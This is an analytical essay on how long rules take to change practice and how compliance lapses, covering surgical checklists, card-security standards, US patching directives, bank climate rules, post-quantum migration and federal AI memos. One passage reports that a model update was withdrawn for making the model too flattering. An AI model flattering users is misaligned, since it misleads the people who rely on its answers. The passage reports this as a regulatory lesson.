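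Other studies partly support Leape's explanation. Van Klei and colleagues (2012) studied more than 25,000 patients at a Dutch hospital. The odds of death fell by more than half where staff had completed the whole checklist, but not where they had completed only part of it. But teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when patients are more likely to die anyway, so these figures may overstate the checklist's effect. Haugen and colleagues (2015) partly avoided this problem by introducing the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths also fell, though not by enough to rule out chance.

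The checklist can probably reduce harm when teams use it properly, though by less in a well-run hospital than the 2009 figures suggest. The Ontario result may largely have been a gap between policy and practice, rather than a gap between means and ends, where people followed a rule that didn't work. Nobody can tell how much each gap contributed, because nobody watched enough of the operations. Even in the eight hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, teams carried out all six tracked safety steps for only 57 percent of patients, up from 34 percent before the checklist.

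### Responsible-AI work in companies

Companies that build or sell AI systems have also introduced policies, committees and checklists. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of the people who do responsible AI work. This work includes testing whether a model treats groups fairly, explaining its outputs and documenting its risks.

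Early studies often described a gap between companies' published principles and their engineers' daily work. Many developers had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had were often acting on their own initiative. More recent studies describe formal policies, mandatory checklists, internal audits and specialist staff. In some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets.

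However, more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff said they had too little time and too few colleagues, and that managers resisted when a test might delay a launch. Some feared that their reviews were turning into "check-the-box" exercises. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the skills to do it. One study in the review found that practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then chose results that made the model look fair.

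Deng and colleagues think that paper compliance, which they call "symbolic compliance", may already be happening in AI companies, and they compare it with what Edelman found in employment law. The evidence does not support a stronger conclusion. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys, while only three observed people at work (contextual inquiry) and two ran controlled experiments. Most of the reported improvement therefore comes from people's own descriptions of what they do. The surgical records in Texas show how much such descriptions can differ from actual practice.

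The review also contains little evidence about the companies that build the most capable models. Most of the studies concern older, predictive machine learning. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study.

### When practice follows the paperwork

Paperwork sometimes comes before change rather than replacing it, because organisations need a policy before they can hire people, train them and give them authority. An early document with no visible effect may therefore be the start of a real change or the whole of the response, and the two can look the same in the first year. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, leaves to future research the question of which conditions might make symbolic structures effective.

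Krieger and colleagues summarise earlier research on which anti-discrimination measures increased the number of women and minority managers. Agreements with federal regulators that set hiring or promotion goals and a timetable increased it, and they gave an outsider a number to check. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes, which restrict a company less, had little effect.

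AI fairness checklists may have moved from paper into practice. In earlier studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, such checklists were rarely part of daily work. By 2024, one study found data scientists and product managers rewriting the items to suit their own projects and building them into their usual tools. This suggests they were using the checklists, since people seldom adapt a form they only mean to file. The prospect of regulation also helped, because staff could use it to argue for money and people before any law applied. In these cases, paperwork gave some employees a reason and a mandate to push for more.

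Hospitals in South Carolina could join a voluntary programme to introduce the surgical checklist, with training and support for staff. Haynes and colleagues (2017) found that between 2010 and 2013 deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 percent at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, and rose from 3.50 to 3.71 percent at the state's other hospitals. The 14 hospitals chose to take part and to finish, so they were probably more committed from the start, and the difference can't be attributed entirely to the checklist. But a checklist's effect may itself depend largely on commitment.

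Paperwork can also delay changes in practice. Once a judge or a regulator accepts a policy as proof of compliance, the organisation has less reason to do the harder work of changing what it does. The English safety files could have had the opposite effect, because the standards forbid a hospital to buy a tool without the maker's file. A supplier that loses a sale because it has no risk assessment will soon produce one. That pressure disappears when the buyer doesn't ask for the file, and about three-quarters of the tools with available data had no recorded file from the maker.

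None of these studies measured the usual time between the first document and the first change in the work, so a forecaster can't add a standard number of years to the date of a policy. Decisions that the paperwork has changed are more useful evidence. A hospital can show that its safety officer refused a purchase or made a supplier fix a fault, and an AI company can show that a failed test delayed a release. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for this kind of evidence, including how a company acted on the risks it found. Reviews that haven't changed a purchase, a product or a date in several years are probably only paperwork.

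## Lapses after compliance is reached

A lapse is the loss of compliance after an organisation has reached it. For example, a hospital with a safety file for every digital tool lapses as soon as its staff start using a new tool without one. A forecast that stops at the end of the compliance lag assumes the organisation will still be following the rule a year later.

Organisations often lapse without anyone deciding to break a rule. For example, the employee who runs the monthly security scan changes jobs and nobody takes over, or the IT department adds a server and forgets to put it on the list of systems to check. The people who wrote the rule may revise it, so a practice that complied in December no longer complies in January. Managers may also move money and attention elsewhere once they have the certificate. The number of fully compliant banks fell from three to none, but the assessments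 were too far apart to show how quickly lapses happen. Assessors check the security of payment cards much more often.

### The card-security standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. Visa released the first version in December 2004, and a council set up by the card companies has maintained it since 2006. Security Management's *Payment Problems* lists its 12 main requirements, which include encrypting card numbers sent over the internet, restricting who can see them, and testing security regularly.

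Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) explain in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* that the amount of checking depends on the merchant's size. A merchant with more than six million card transactions a year needs an on-site audit by a qualified assessor, usually from an outside company approved by the council. A merchant with fewer than a million fills in a self-assessment questionnaire and must pass a remote security scan every three months.

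The card companies and the merchant's own bank enforce PCI DSS through their contracts. It is not a law, and the council does not enforce it. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites industry sources that put the penalties at $5,000 to $100,000 a month.

### What interim checks find

Some organisations have an assessor check them several months before their annual assessment is due. The American telecoms company Verizon has published the results of such interim checks for more than a decade. The figures below come from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024):

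| Year | Organisations with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The middle column shows roughly what share of previously compliant organisations were still compliant at the interim check. Nearly all the organisations checked had passed an earlier assessment, so most of those that failed had lapsed. People often misquote the column as the share of all merchants that comply, and Park and Hastings use the 2022 figure this way.

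The most direct figure on lapses is an older one from Verizon (2015), which found that only 28.6 percent of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing.

Verizon sells PCI assessments and advice, so it benefits when companies worry about compliance. Its 2015 report used assessments by its own staff, mostly at large multinational firms. The 2024 edition pools data from six assessment companies, including Verizon.

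The samples are also small, and the figures have changed between editions. Verizon (2016) first gave 37.1 percent for 2015, and PYMNTS's *Verizon* (2018) reported 52.5 percent for 2017. The percentages for 2022 fit 11 of 34 organisations having every control in place, and those for 2023 fit nine of 63. With so few organisations, the true rate for similar firms in 2023 could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 25 percent, and part of the fall from 2022 may be chance.

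Most lapses seem to be small. Full compliance was least common in 2023 and most common in 2016, yet the average organisation was missing a smaller share of its controls in 2023. A small lapse can still be dangerous, because a thief may need only one unpatched server.

The requirement to test security regularly ranked last for full compliance in every year from 2014 to 2023, when 47.6 percent of organisations met it. Security Management gives some of the reasons: companies put off a scan until the month before they need a clean result, then find faults they can't repair in time, and nobody supervises the handover when staff duties change. Other companies switch scanning suppliers or lose the results, according to Digital Transactions' *Nearly Two-Thirds of Organizations Fall Out of PCI Compliance a Year Later* (2015). This requirement is particularly bad to neglect because regular testing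 is how a company would notice its other lapses.

### Had they complied in the first place?

Some apparent lapses may be faults that the earlier assessment missed. Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 deliberate security weaknesses, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle detect, and paid six commercial services to scan it. All six services certified versions of the shop that still had serious faults, such as sending sensitive information without encryption. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping websites and found that 86 percent had at least one fault that should have disqualified them.

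These results apply to the remote scans that small merchants rely on. Rahaman and colleagues did not test on-site audits, which produced Verizon's data and should be harder for a non-compliant company to pass. But on-site auditors also check only a selection of sites and systems on particular days. The retailer Target had been certified as compliant before thieves stole the details of 40 million cards from it in 2013.

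Park and Hastings blame weak enforcement, because the bank that is supposed to penalise a merchant also earns money from it and may not want to lose it as a customer. This is plausible, but their comparison with other rules adds little support. They estimate compliance at 92 percent for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and 87 percent for the GDPR, but they derive both figures from the number of penalties, so a law whose regulator never penalised anyone would score 100 percent. Weak enforcement also doesn't easily explain why Verizon's figure rose to 55 percent and then fell to 14 percent, since the banks were in charge throughout.

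### Version 4.0

The PCI Security Standards Council published version 4.0 of its standard in March 2022 and retired the previous version two years later. Of the 64 new requirements, 13 applied at once and the other 51 took effect on 31 March 2025, according to the council's *Now is the Time for Organizations to Adopt the Future-Dated Requirements* (2024). In a survey of 250 North American decision-makers reported by Corporate Compliance Insights (2023), 64 percent said they would probably need more time.

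The council kept the date but made one of the tests easier. Criminals can plant a small program, or script, on a payment page to copy card numbers as customers type them, and version 4.0 requires merchants to control and monitor the scripts on those pages. On 30 January 2025, two months before the deadline, the council removed those requirements from the questionnaire for merchants that outsource all their card handling (Malone, 2025, *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A*). Online merchants using the questionnaire now confirm instead that their site is not susceptible to script attacks. The requirements stayed in the standard, so a merchant's answers are now weaker evidence of whether it meets them.

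Evidence on uptake since the deadline is mostly anecdotal. *From Best Practice to Mandate*, by Frazier & Deeter, a firm that sells assessments, says some organisations were ready on the day but many were scrambling to catch up, partly because people had assumed a colleague was handling the changes. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Community Meeting Workshop Summary* (2025) says participants at an industry workshop reported that more organisations were working on compliance all year round. People who attend such workshops are probably more committed than the average merchant.

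### A model of lapses

A simple model shows how lapses limit compliance. Suppose that each year a share *a* of the non-compliant firms comply and a share *d* of the compliant firms lapse. If *c* is the share of firms that comply, it stops changing when as many firms gain compliance as lose it:

a(1 − c) = dc, so c = a/(a + d).

The table uses Verizon's 2015 figure for *d*, rounded to 0.71, and a much lower lapse rate for comparison:

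| Non-compliant firms that comply each year (*a*) | Long-run compliance, *d* = 0.71 | Long-run compliance, *d* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 33% |
| 25% | 26% | 56% |
| 50% | 41% | 71% |
| 75% | 51% | 79% |
| 100% | 58% | 83% |

With the higher lapse rate, compliance never rises above 58 percent, even if every non-compliant firm corrects its failures within a year. If half of them do, a regulator raises compliance more by cutting the lapse rate to 20 percent than by getting the other half to comply within a year too.

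Early figures can also mislead. Starting from zero, with *a* at 50 percent and *d* at 71 percent, compliance reaches 50 percent after one year, falls to 40 percent after two years and then settles near 41 percent. An observer might think from the drop that firms had stopped trying, although neither rate has changed.

The model treats all firms alike, but some probably comply for years and others lapse every time. Also, 0.71 is only a rough annual rate, because the checks took place less than a year after the firms passed. If the typical gap was eight months and firms lapsed at a steady rate, about 85 percent would lapse in a full year.

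A revised rule raises *d*, because some firms that met the old version don't meet the new one. Take the better-behaved group, with *a* at 50 percent, *d* at 20 percent and long-run compliance of 71 percent. If half of the firms that would otherwise have stayed compliant fail the new version, the lapse rate for that year becomes

1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Compliance falls to 43 percent, then recovers to 63 percent after one year and 69 percent after two. If the rule changed this much every year, compliance would settle at about 45 percent.

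A revision to a standard can do harm even before it takes effect. Verizon's 2023 checks still used the old version of the standard, so no organisation could fail them for missing a new requirement. Verizon suggests that preparing for version 4.0 took time and attention away from existing controls.

### When the model itself changes

The card standard has had 11 updates in 20 years, while AI developers often update a model several times a year. An update can unintentionally change how the model behaves, so one version's test results may not apply to the next. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company later said that its pre-release tests had generally looked good, but none had specifically measured flattery.

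Suppose each update has a 10 percent chance of undoing a safety property that the developer had tested, such as refusing to help make a nerve agent. After six updates without a new test, the chance that the property has survived them all is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

This gives a yearly lapse rate of 47 percent, even though the rule hasn't changed and nobody has neglected a control. The 10 percent is only an illustration, and the real figure will vary with the size of the update and the property being tested. A developer that repeats the test before every release can catch most of these lapses before they affect users. Repeating an automated test is much cheaper than repeating an on-site audit, though tests that rely on human experts still take time.

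Current AI rules require new compliance work after only some updates. Once the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act apply, providers will need a new conformity assessment when they substantially modify a system, but not when they make changes planned in the original assessment. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. But each developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

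A developer could therefore release ten small updates, none of them substantial, that together change the model a good deal. Testing at fixed intervals would help. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models partly provides for this. It asks signatories to update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, though there are some exceptions, including one for models that haven't changed.

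## Requirements that changed practice within weeks or months

The US government has sent its civilian agencies a report on their unpatched software every week, which is far more often than card auditors check merchants. The agencies once took about five months to fix a dangerous flaw, but under a 2015 order they fixed most such flaws within a month.

Five conditions might explain such a fast change: a narrow task, a short deadline, measurement by someone outside the organisation, a penalty for being late, and a threat that people can see coming. Fast cases tend to meet several of these conditions, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. The patching orders help a little, because the government gave agencies short deadlines but did not fine those that missed them.

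### From 149 days to 20

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must obey by law. On 21 May 2015 it issued one of the first, CISA's *BOD 15-01* (2015), which covered critical flaws in systems reachable from the internet. DHS scanned those systems from outside and reported what it found. Agencies had 30 days from each weekly report to fix the critical flaws, according to iTnews' *Tightened vulnerability remediation deadlines for US govt agencies*.

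Before the order, agencies took an average of 149 days to patch a critical flaw after they were alerted to it. By 2019 that average had fallen to 20 days. Chris Krebs, then head of CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency, gave both figures in FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149*. An official quoted by FedTech (2019) said there were hundreds of unpatched critical flaws in 2015 and often only a handful four years later.

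The auditors at GAO also judged the programme effective, and they have less reason to praise it than the officials who run it. Agencies fixed 87 percent of critical flaws on time by 2017, and DHS validated the fixes. Over four years the rate was 69 percent, or about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws. Officials attributed a later decline to the 35-day government shutdown that began in late 2018. MeriTalk found in the department's budget papers that agencies met their deadlines only about half the time. That figure also covers "high" flaws, one level below critical, so it does not necessarily contradict GAO's.

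The 20 days are the time it took to fix one flaw, not the time the order took to change practice. That took at least a few weeks, because the first flaws were not due to be fixed until then, and at most about two years, if we take the 87 percent as evidence that practice had changed.

Agencies had already been alerted to the flaws they took 149 days to fix, so alerts alone had not made them act quickly. The order added a deadline and a legal duty to meet it, and DHS's regular scans provided an outside check on whether the flaws were still there.

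### Shorter deadlines, fewer urgent flaws

Later orders changed the deadline, the starting point of the clock and the choice of flaws:

| Order | Flaws covered | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Critical, on internet-facing systems | 30 days from the weekly report |
| 2019 | Critical and high, on internet-facing systems | 15 days for critical and 30 for high, from detection |
| 2021 | Those that attackers are known to use | At first one week, two weeks or six months; from spring 2022 usually three weeks |
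| 2026 | All, ranked by risk | Three days for the most dangerous, longer for the rest |

In practice, CISA's 2019 order, *BOD 19-02*, more than halved the time agencies had to fix flaws. As FedTech pointed out, agencies still learned of flaws from a weekly report, so an agency could lose up to a week of its 15 days before it knew of one. The order also required agencies to stop blocking the scanner and to notify CISA within five working days when their internet addresses changed. Without these rules, an agency could have had a clean report because the scanner never reached its worst systems.

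In 2021 CISA began the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers were already using. According to Security Magazine, it started with about 200 flaws from 2017 to 2020 and 90 from 2021. Federal agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed deadlines, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes.

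The newest order, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), replaced both of these on 10 June 2026. It ranks each flaw by four questions. Is the affected system exposed to the public? Is the flaw on the list? Can an attacker automate the whole attack? Would the attacker gain total control or only partial control? Four questions with two answers each give

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

combinations. If a flaw has the worst answer to all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Agencies may defer work on low-risk flaws, which frees staff for the dangerous ones. One reason CISA (2026) gave for the change was that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

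*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Three days are enough only if a patch already exists and the agency can install it without weeks of testing. A hospital that has to agree to every restart, like those in the Australian study, would struggle to meet that deadline. Weekly reports would also be too slow for checking compliance with a three-day deadline, so the order relies on automated reporting as well as scans.

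Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the new timelines, so it is too early to know how often they will meet them. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, made matching rules mandatory by the same date, which should help agencies that run their software on someone else's servers.

### Does the list make people patch faster?

Most organisations do not have to follow CISA's list, but they can use it to decide what to fix first. The security company Bitsight scanned more than a million organisations, including companies, schools and local governments. The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others* reports that Bitsight found a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. Verizon's figures for 2026 show a much shorter median of 43 days for listed flaws, though organisations fully fixed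 only 26 percent of them.

It would be wrong to conclude that patching had become four times as fast:

| Figure | Whose systems | Which flaws | Kind of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | US civilian agencies | Critical | Average from the alert |
| 174 days | Over a million organisations | Listed | Median |
| 621 days | The same | Not listed | Median |
| 43 days | Organisations in Verizon's data | Listed | Median, presumably of fixed flaws only |

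The 43-day median almost certainly covers only the flaws that were fixed, since organisations fixed just 26 percent of those listed. If 26 of every 100 listed flaws are fixed, half of them within 43 days, then 87 are still open after 43 days. A median that included the open flaws would be much longer, just as the lag for banks was misleadingly short because it was based on the few that complied.

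How long a change appears to take also depends on the starting date. A patch for one flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and sharing code, came out in January 2024. CISA added the flaw to its list almost four months later, when more than 40 percent of GitLab installations were still unpatched. Measuring from the listing instead of the patch would leave out those months.

Bitsight's two medians are easier to compare with each other, but they don't show that listing a flaw gets it fixed sooner. CISA lists only flaws that attackers already use, and many organisations would have hurried to fix those anyway because the supplier had sent a warning or a competitor had been hacked. Within the list, organisations fixed flaws used in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, 2.5 times as fast as other flaws. Urgency probably explains some of that difference, but CISA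 also marks the ransomware flaws and tends to give them shorter deadlines.

Few of the million organisations had a legal duty to fix the listed flaws, so such a duty cannot explain most of the gap between 174 and 621 days. The remaining explanations are that the listed flaws were more urgent and that the list was a useful guide, and nobody has separated the two. A study could do so by taking flaws that attackers began using at about the same time and comparing those CISA listed at once with those it listed months later.

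The effect of the duty itself shows up better when agencies and other organisations face the same listed flaws. Federal agencies were 63 percent more likely than others to meet CISA's deadlines. About 40 percent of other organisations did so, which would put agencies at roughly

0.40 × 1.63 ≈ 65 percent.

Part of this difference may come from agencies having more security staff than a school or a small town. If agencies were also 63 percent more likely to fix unlisted flaws within the same time, the order would have added nothing. But the drop from 149 days to 20 is measured against the agencies' own past, when they presumably had much the same staff. Together the two comparisons make it likely that a binding deadline speeds up patching, though they don't show by how much.

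### A penalty for every day

Unlike the patching orders, the ECB's climate-risk requirements eventually carried a penalty. In November 2020 the ECB published a non-binding guide with 13 expectations for how banks should manage climate and environmental risks, such as a flood that destroys the buildings securing their mortgages. A year later the ECB reported that none of the 112 banks it had reviewed was close to meeting all the expectations.

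In 2022 the ECB split the work into steps with deadlines. By the end of March 2023, each bank had to assess which of these risks were large enough to matter to its business. Banks had to meet the requirements on governance and risk management by the end of 2023, and all the remaining requirements by the end of 2024. When banks fell short on the first step, the ECB sent binding decisions to more than twenty of them, most with the threat of a periodic penalty.

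A periodic penalty grows for each day that a bank stays in breach after the date set in the ECB's decision. EU law limits the daily amount to 5 percent of the bank's average daily turnover and the duration to six months. The ECB imposed its first such penalty over climate risk in November 2025, charging the Spanish bank Abanca €187,650 for 65 days of breach in 2024. This was five years after the guide and more than two and a half years after the first deadline.

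The penalty comes to about €2,900 a day, which is tiny for a bank that earns hundreds of millions of euros a year, but a daily penalty can still make delay unprofitable. In the earlier example, an organisation that put off £10 million of work saved £600,000 a year in interest, or about £1,640 a day. A penalty of £2,900 a day would exceed that saving, and the organisation could not hope to escape notice, because the regulator already knows about the breach. If the work cost £30 million, though, delay would save about £4,900 a day, which is more than the penalty. A daily penalty therefore has to rise with the cost of the work.

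Far fewer banks lacked the basics by late 2025, and the threat of penalties probably helped. The number of penalties is a poor measure of their effect, because a bank that complies in time pays nothing. But the ECB had also set dates, reviewed each bank and started with a fairly narrow task, so the improvement can't be credited to the threat alone. The ECB didn't reach that point quickly either. It first had to turn a general expectation into a specific duty for a named bank, with a date for checking whether the bank had done it.

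### A threat that moves the deadline

In December 2026 a new threat gave organisations a reason to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which many had planned to spread over a decade. Public-key cryptography protects most internet traffic. Computers use it to agree on secret keys (key establishment) and to show that a message or a piece of software is genuine (digital signatures). Its older forms depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

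No quantum computer can break current encryption yet, but an attacker can copy encrypted files today and decrypt them once one can. In 2022 a presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for the US government's switch to post-quantum encryption, according to The Hacker News (2026). NIST, the US standards agency, published the first post-quantum standards in 2024. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes federal policy before 2026 as largely standards and planning.

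The deadlines began to change in June 2026, when the White House issued *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order that cites the danger from quantum computers. Civilian agencies must switch their most sensitive systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 for key establishment and by the end of 2031 for signatures. Sectigo's *The U.S. government pushes internal PQC migration deadline from 2035 to 2031* explains that key establishment comes first because attackers may already be copying encrypted files to decrypt later.

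Two separate findings made with AI followed in the first week of December. Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards, though not enough to break them in practice. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. The other finding is still secret. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography now in use (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not consider these weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

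The National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged the operators of national security systems, on 2 December, to switch faster. The same day, eight companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft backed the government's call in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, without naming a date for their own systems. Only some of the dates have changed:

| Step | Earlier date | Date now | Status |
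|---|---|---|---|
| Key establishment, agencies' most sensitive systems | 2035 | End of 2030 | Ordered, subject to funding |
| Digital signatures, the same systems | 2035 | End of 2031 | Ordered, subject to funding |
| Federal contractors | None | End of 2030 | Proposed rule due by 19 December 2026 |
| New purchases for national security systems | 1 January 2027 | Same | Required |
| NIST disallows the old algorithms | After 2035 | Same | Final report, October 2026 |
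| Google's own systems | – | 2029 | Company target |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | "Several years out" | First half of 2027 | Company plan |

The December findings changed only the date in the last row. The federal dates had changed almost six months before the findings. The purchasing rule had also been set before the NSA's advisory, which came out 30 days before the rule was due to start, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Otto describes 2030 as the federal deadline for completing the transition, but the order covers only the most sensitive civilian systems and gives signatures another year.

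NIST's timetable still leaves room for delay elsewhere. Its October report discourages use of the old algorithms after 2030 at every approved key size (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026), but disallows them only after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). In its December statement, NIST said that it and other cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections, so these dates may move as well.

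Nobody can yet measure how far the December announcements have changed practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have a better chance than most of keeping to their plan, because they are young companies with few very old systems, but they still depend on suppliers. The experience of the banks that expected in 2019 to comply within two years is a reason to treat the first half of 2027 as an early estimate. Anyone who connects to a company's website can see which method of key establishment it uses, but outsiders can't check the connections between the company's internal servers.

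Agencies have a harder job because they must first find every place where their software uses the old algorithms, then deal with equipment that nobody can patch. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that owners of military and intelligence systems may have to keep equipment running for decades. If agencies replaced 10 percent of their remaining old equipment each year, as with the rear-view cameras, they would replace only about 38 percent of the total between the June order and the end of 2030. To meet the deadline, they will have to replace working equipment early.

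The threat is also hard to assess. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has disclosed which algorithms are affected, or whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advisory that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. Hurst was less confident in that reading because the NSA had already preferred larger keys in earlier guidance. An organisation cannot tell from this which of its systems to replace first, whereas CISA's patching list gives the exact flaw and the deadline for fixing it.

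Secrecy may still be right, since publishing the details would help attackers before anyone could switch. Haste is also risky, because if someone later breaks one of the new standards, organisations will have to change again. Hurst therefore wants them to build systems in which they can replace an algorithm without an outage. That takes longer than a single replacement, but it would make the next one faster.

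### Which conditions carry over to broad requirements

Agencies patched much faster without a penalty, so a penalty isn't necessary for speed. A visible threat isn't enough by itself. The median organisation in Bitsight's data took almost six months to fix a flaw on CISA's list, even though attackers were using every flaw on it. Outside measurement doesn't always bring full compliance. Supervisors rated the largest banks four times and most still didn't fully comply, though ratings years apart put much less pressure on a manager than a weekly scan does.

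The narrow task is probably the most important condition, partly because it makes the others possible. When a supplier has already written a patch, a government can reasonably require organisations to install it within days, and a scanner can easily check whether they have. An organisation required to manage risk well has to work out what the risks are, decide how much of each to accept and change how people make decisions, and two competent assessors may disagree about whether it has finished. A 30-day deadline for this work would mostly produce documents rather than changes in practice.

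Regulators can still split a broad requirement into narrower ones, as the ECB did when it asked banks to assess their risks before managing them. They could give a hospital 30 days to list its clinical software, another 90 to assess the ten most dangerous tools, and a fixed time to correct each serious fault. They could also apply daily penalties to each step, because each has a date and a result that an inspector can check. The order of the steps matters too. CISA let agencies postpone low-risk flaws, whereas the Basel Committee expected banks to meet all eleven principles at the same time.

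If a broad requirement is split into parts, organisations will concentrate on the parts that someone counts. A hospital might finish its list and its ten assessments on time and then buy the next product without asking whether it is safe. Outside measurement can limit this if the inspector also tests whether the organisation meets the whole requirement, as bank supervisors do with fire drills. A hospital inspector could pick a recent purchase and ask who assessed it, what they found and what the hospital changed as a result. Such tests cost far more than a scan, so inspectors will run them less often, and broad requirements will probably change practice more slowly even when regulators do everything else well.

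## AI rules in organisations that use AI

Most AI rules for deployers set broad duties, such as testing the system, watching for harm and keeping a person in charge. The best evidence on how such rules work comes from the US federal government, which told its agencies in March 2024 to apply safeguards to their riskiest AI or stop using it. Agencies must also publish lists of the AI they use, so outsiders can compare successive lists to see what each agency did around the deadline for applying the safeguards. A New York City law on hiring software and a British register of government algorithms provide smaller cases.

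### A deadline that moved by 16 months

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued the first rules on 28 March 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) covered AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for each such use or stop it, a legal lag of 248 days. If an agency could not feasibly meet the deadline for a particular use, OMB could grant one extension of up to a year.

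Agencies also had to publish compliance plans by September 2024. Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, found plans from 31 of 50 agencies, and some of the plans did little more than repeat the memo. Agencies had to describe any barriers to using AI responsibly, and the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote that it planned to set up a working group to identify them.

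By the December deadline, OMB had granted extensions for 206 of the 227 uses that agencies had flagged (91 percent), according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. But *AI in Action*, a government summary, reports that by 16 December agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of the flagged uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. These were two of the practices for which agencies had most often asked for more time. Agencies had to apply for extensions before 15 October, so some probably finished the work after applying.

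The extensions would have run out by December 2025, but a new administration replaced the memo before then. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, came out on 3 April 2025 and gave agencies 365 days to comply. This moved the deadline to 3 April 2026 and increased the legal lag, counted from the first memo, from 248 days to 736. Most of the practices changed little, so an agency that had complied early had wasted little effort.

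Both memos bind agencies, but M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for the public. OMB therefore has to do the enforcing.

### Seven practices and several exits

M-25-21 applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, health or access to services. It lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. For each high-impact use, the agency has seven duties:

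| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for results expected in real use and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and likely effects; have someone outside the project review them; have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Monitoring | Keep checking for errors, harm and changes in the system |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and act on it |
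| Human oversight | Keep people accountable, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review, where appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

An agency can add a feedback form quickly, but testing a supplier's product without access to its code is harder. The memo lets agencies do this by sending the product queries and studying the answers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that contractors helped develop 72 percent of the fully deployed uses for which agencies gave details. Agencies could learn from one another which contract terms give them the right to test, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that four large buyers, including Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, were not systematically recording what they learned.

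An agency can also lawfully avoid some or all of these duties. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or block critical operations. The agency can also decide that a use on the list of 15 isn't high-impact. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could make that decision, after a documented risk assessment. The 2025 memo, M-25-21, made this easier by allowing another "appropriate agency official" to make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing. It also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration.

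### What 28 agencies showed in April 2026

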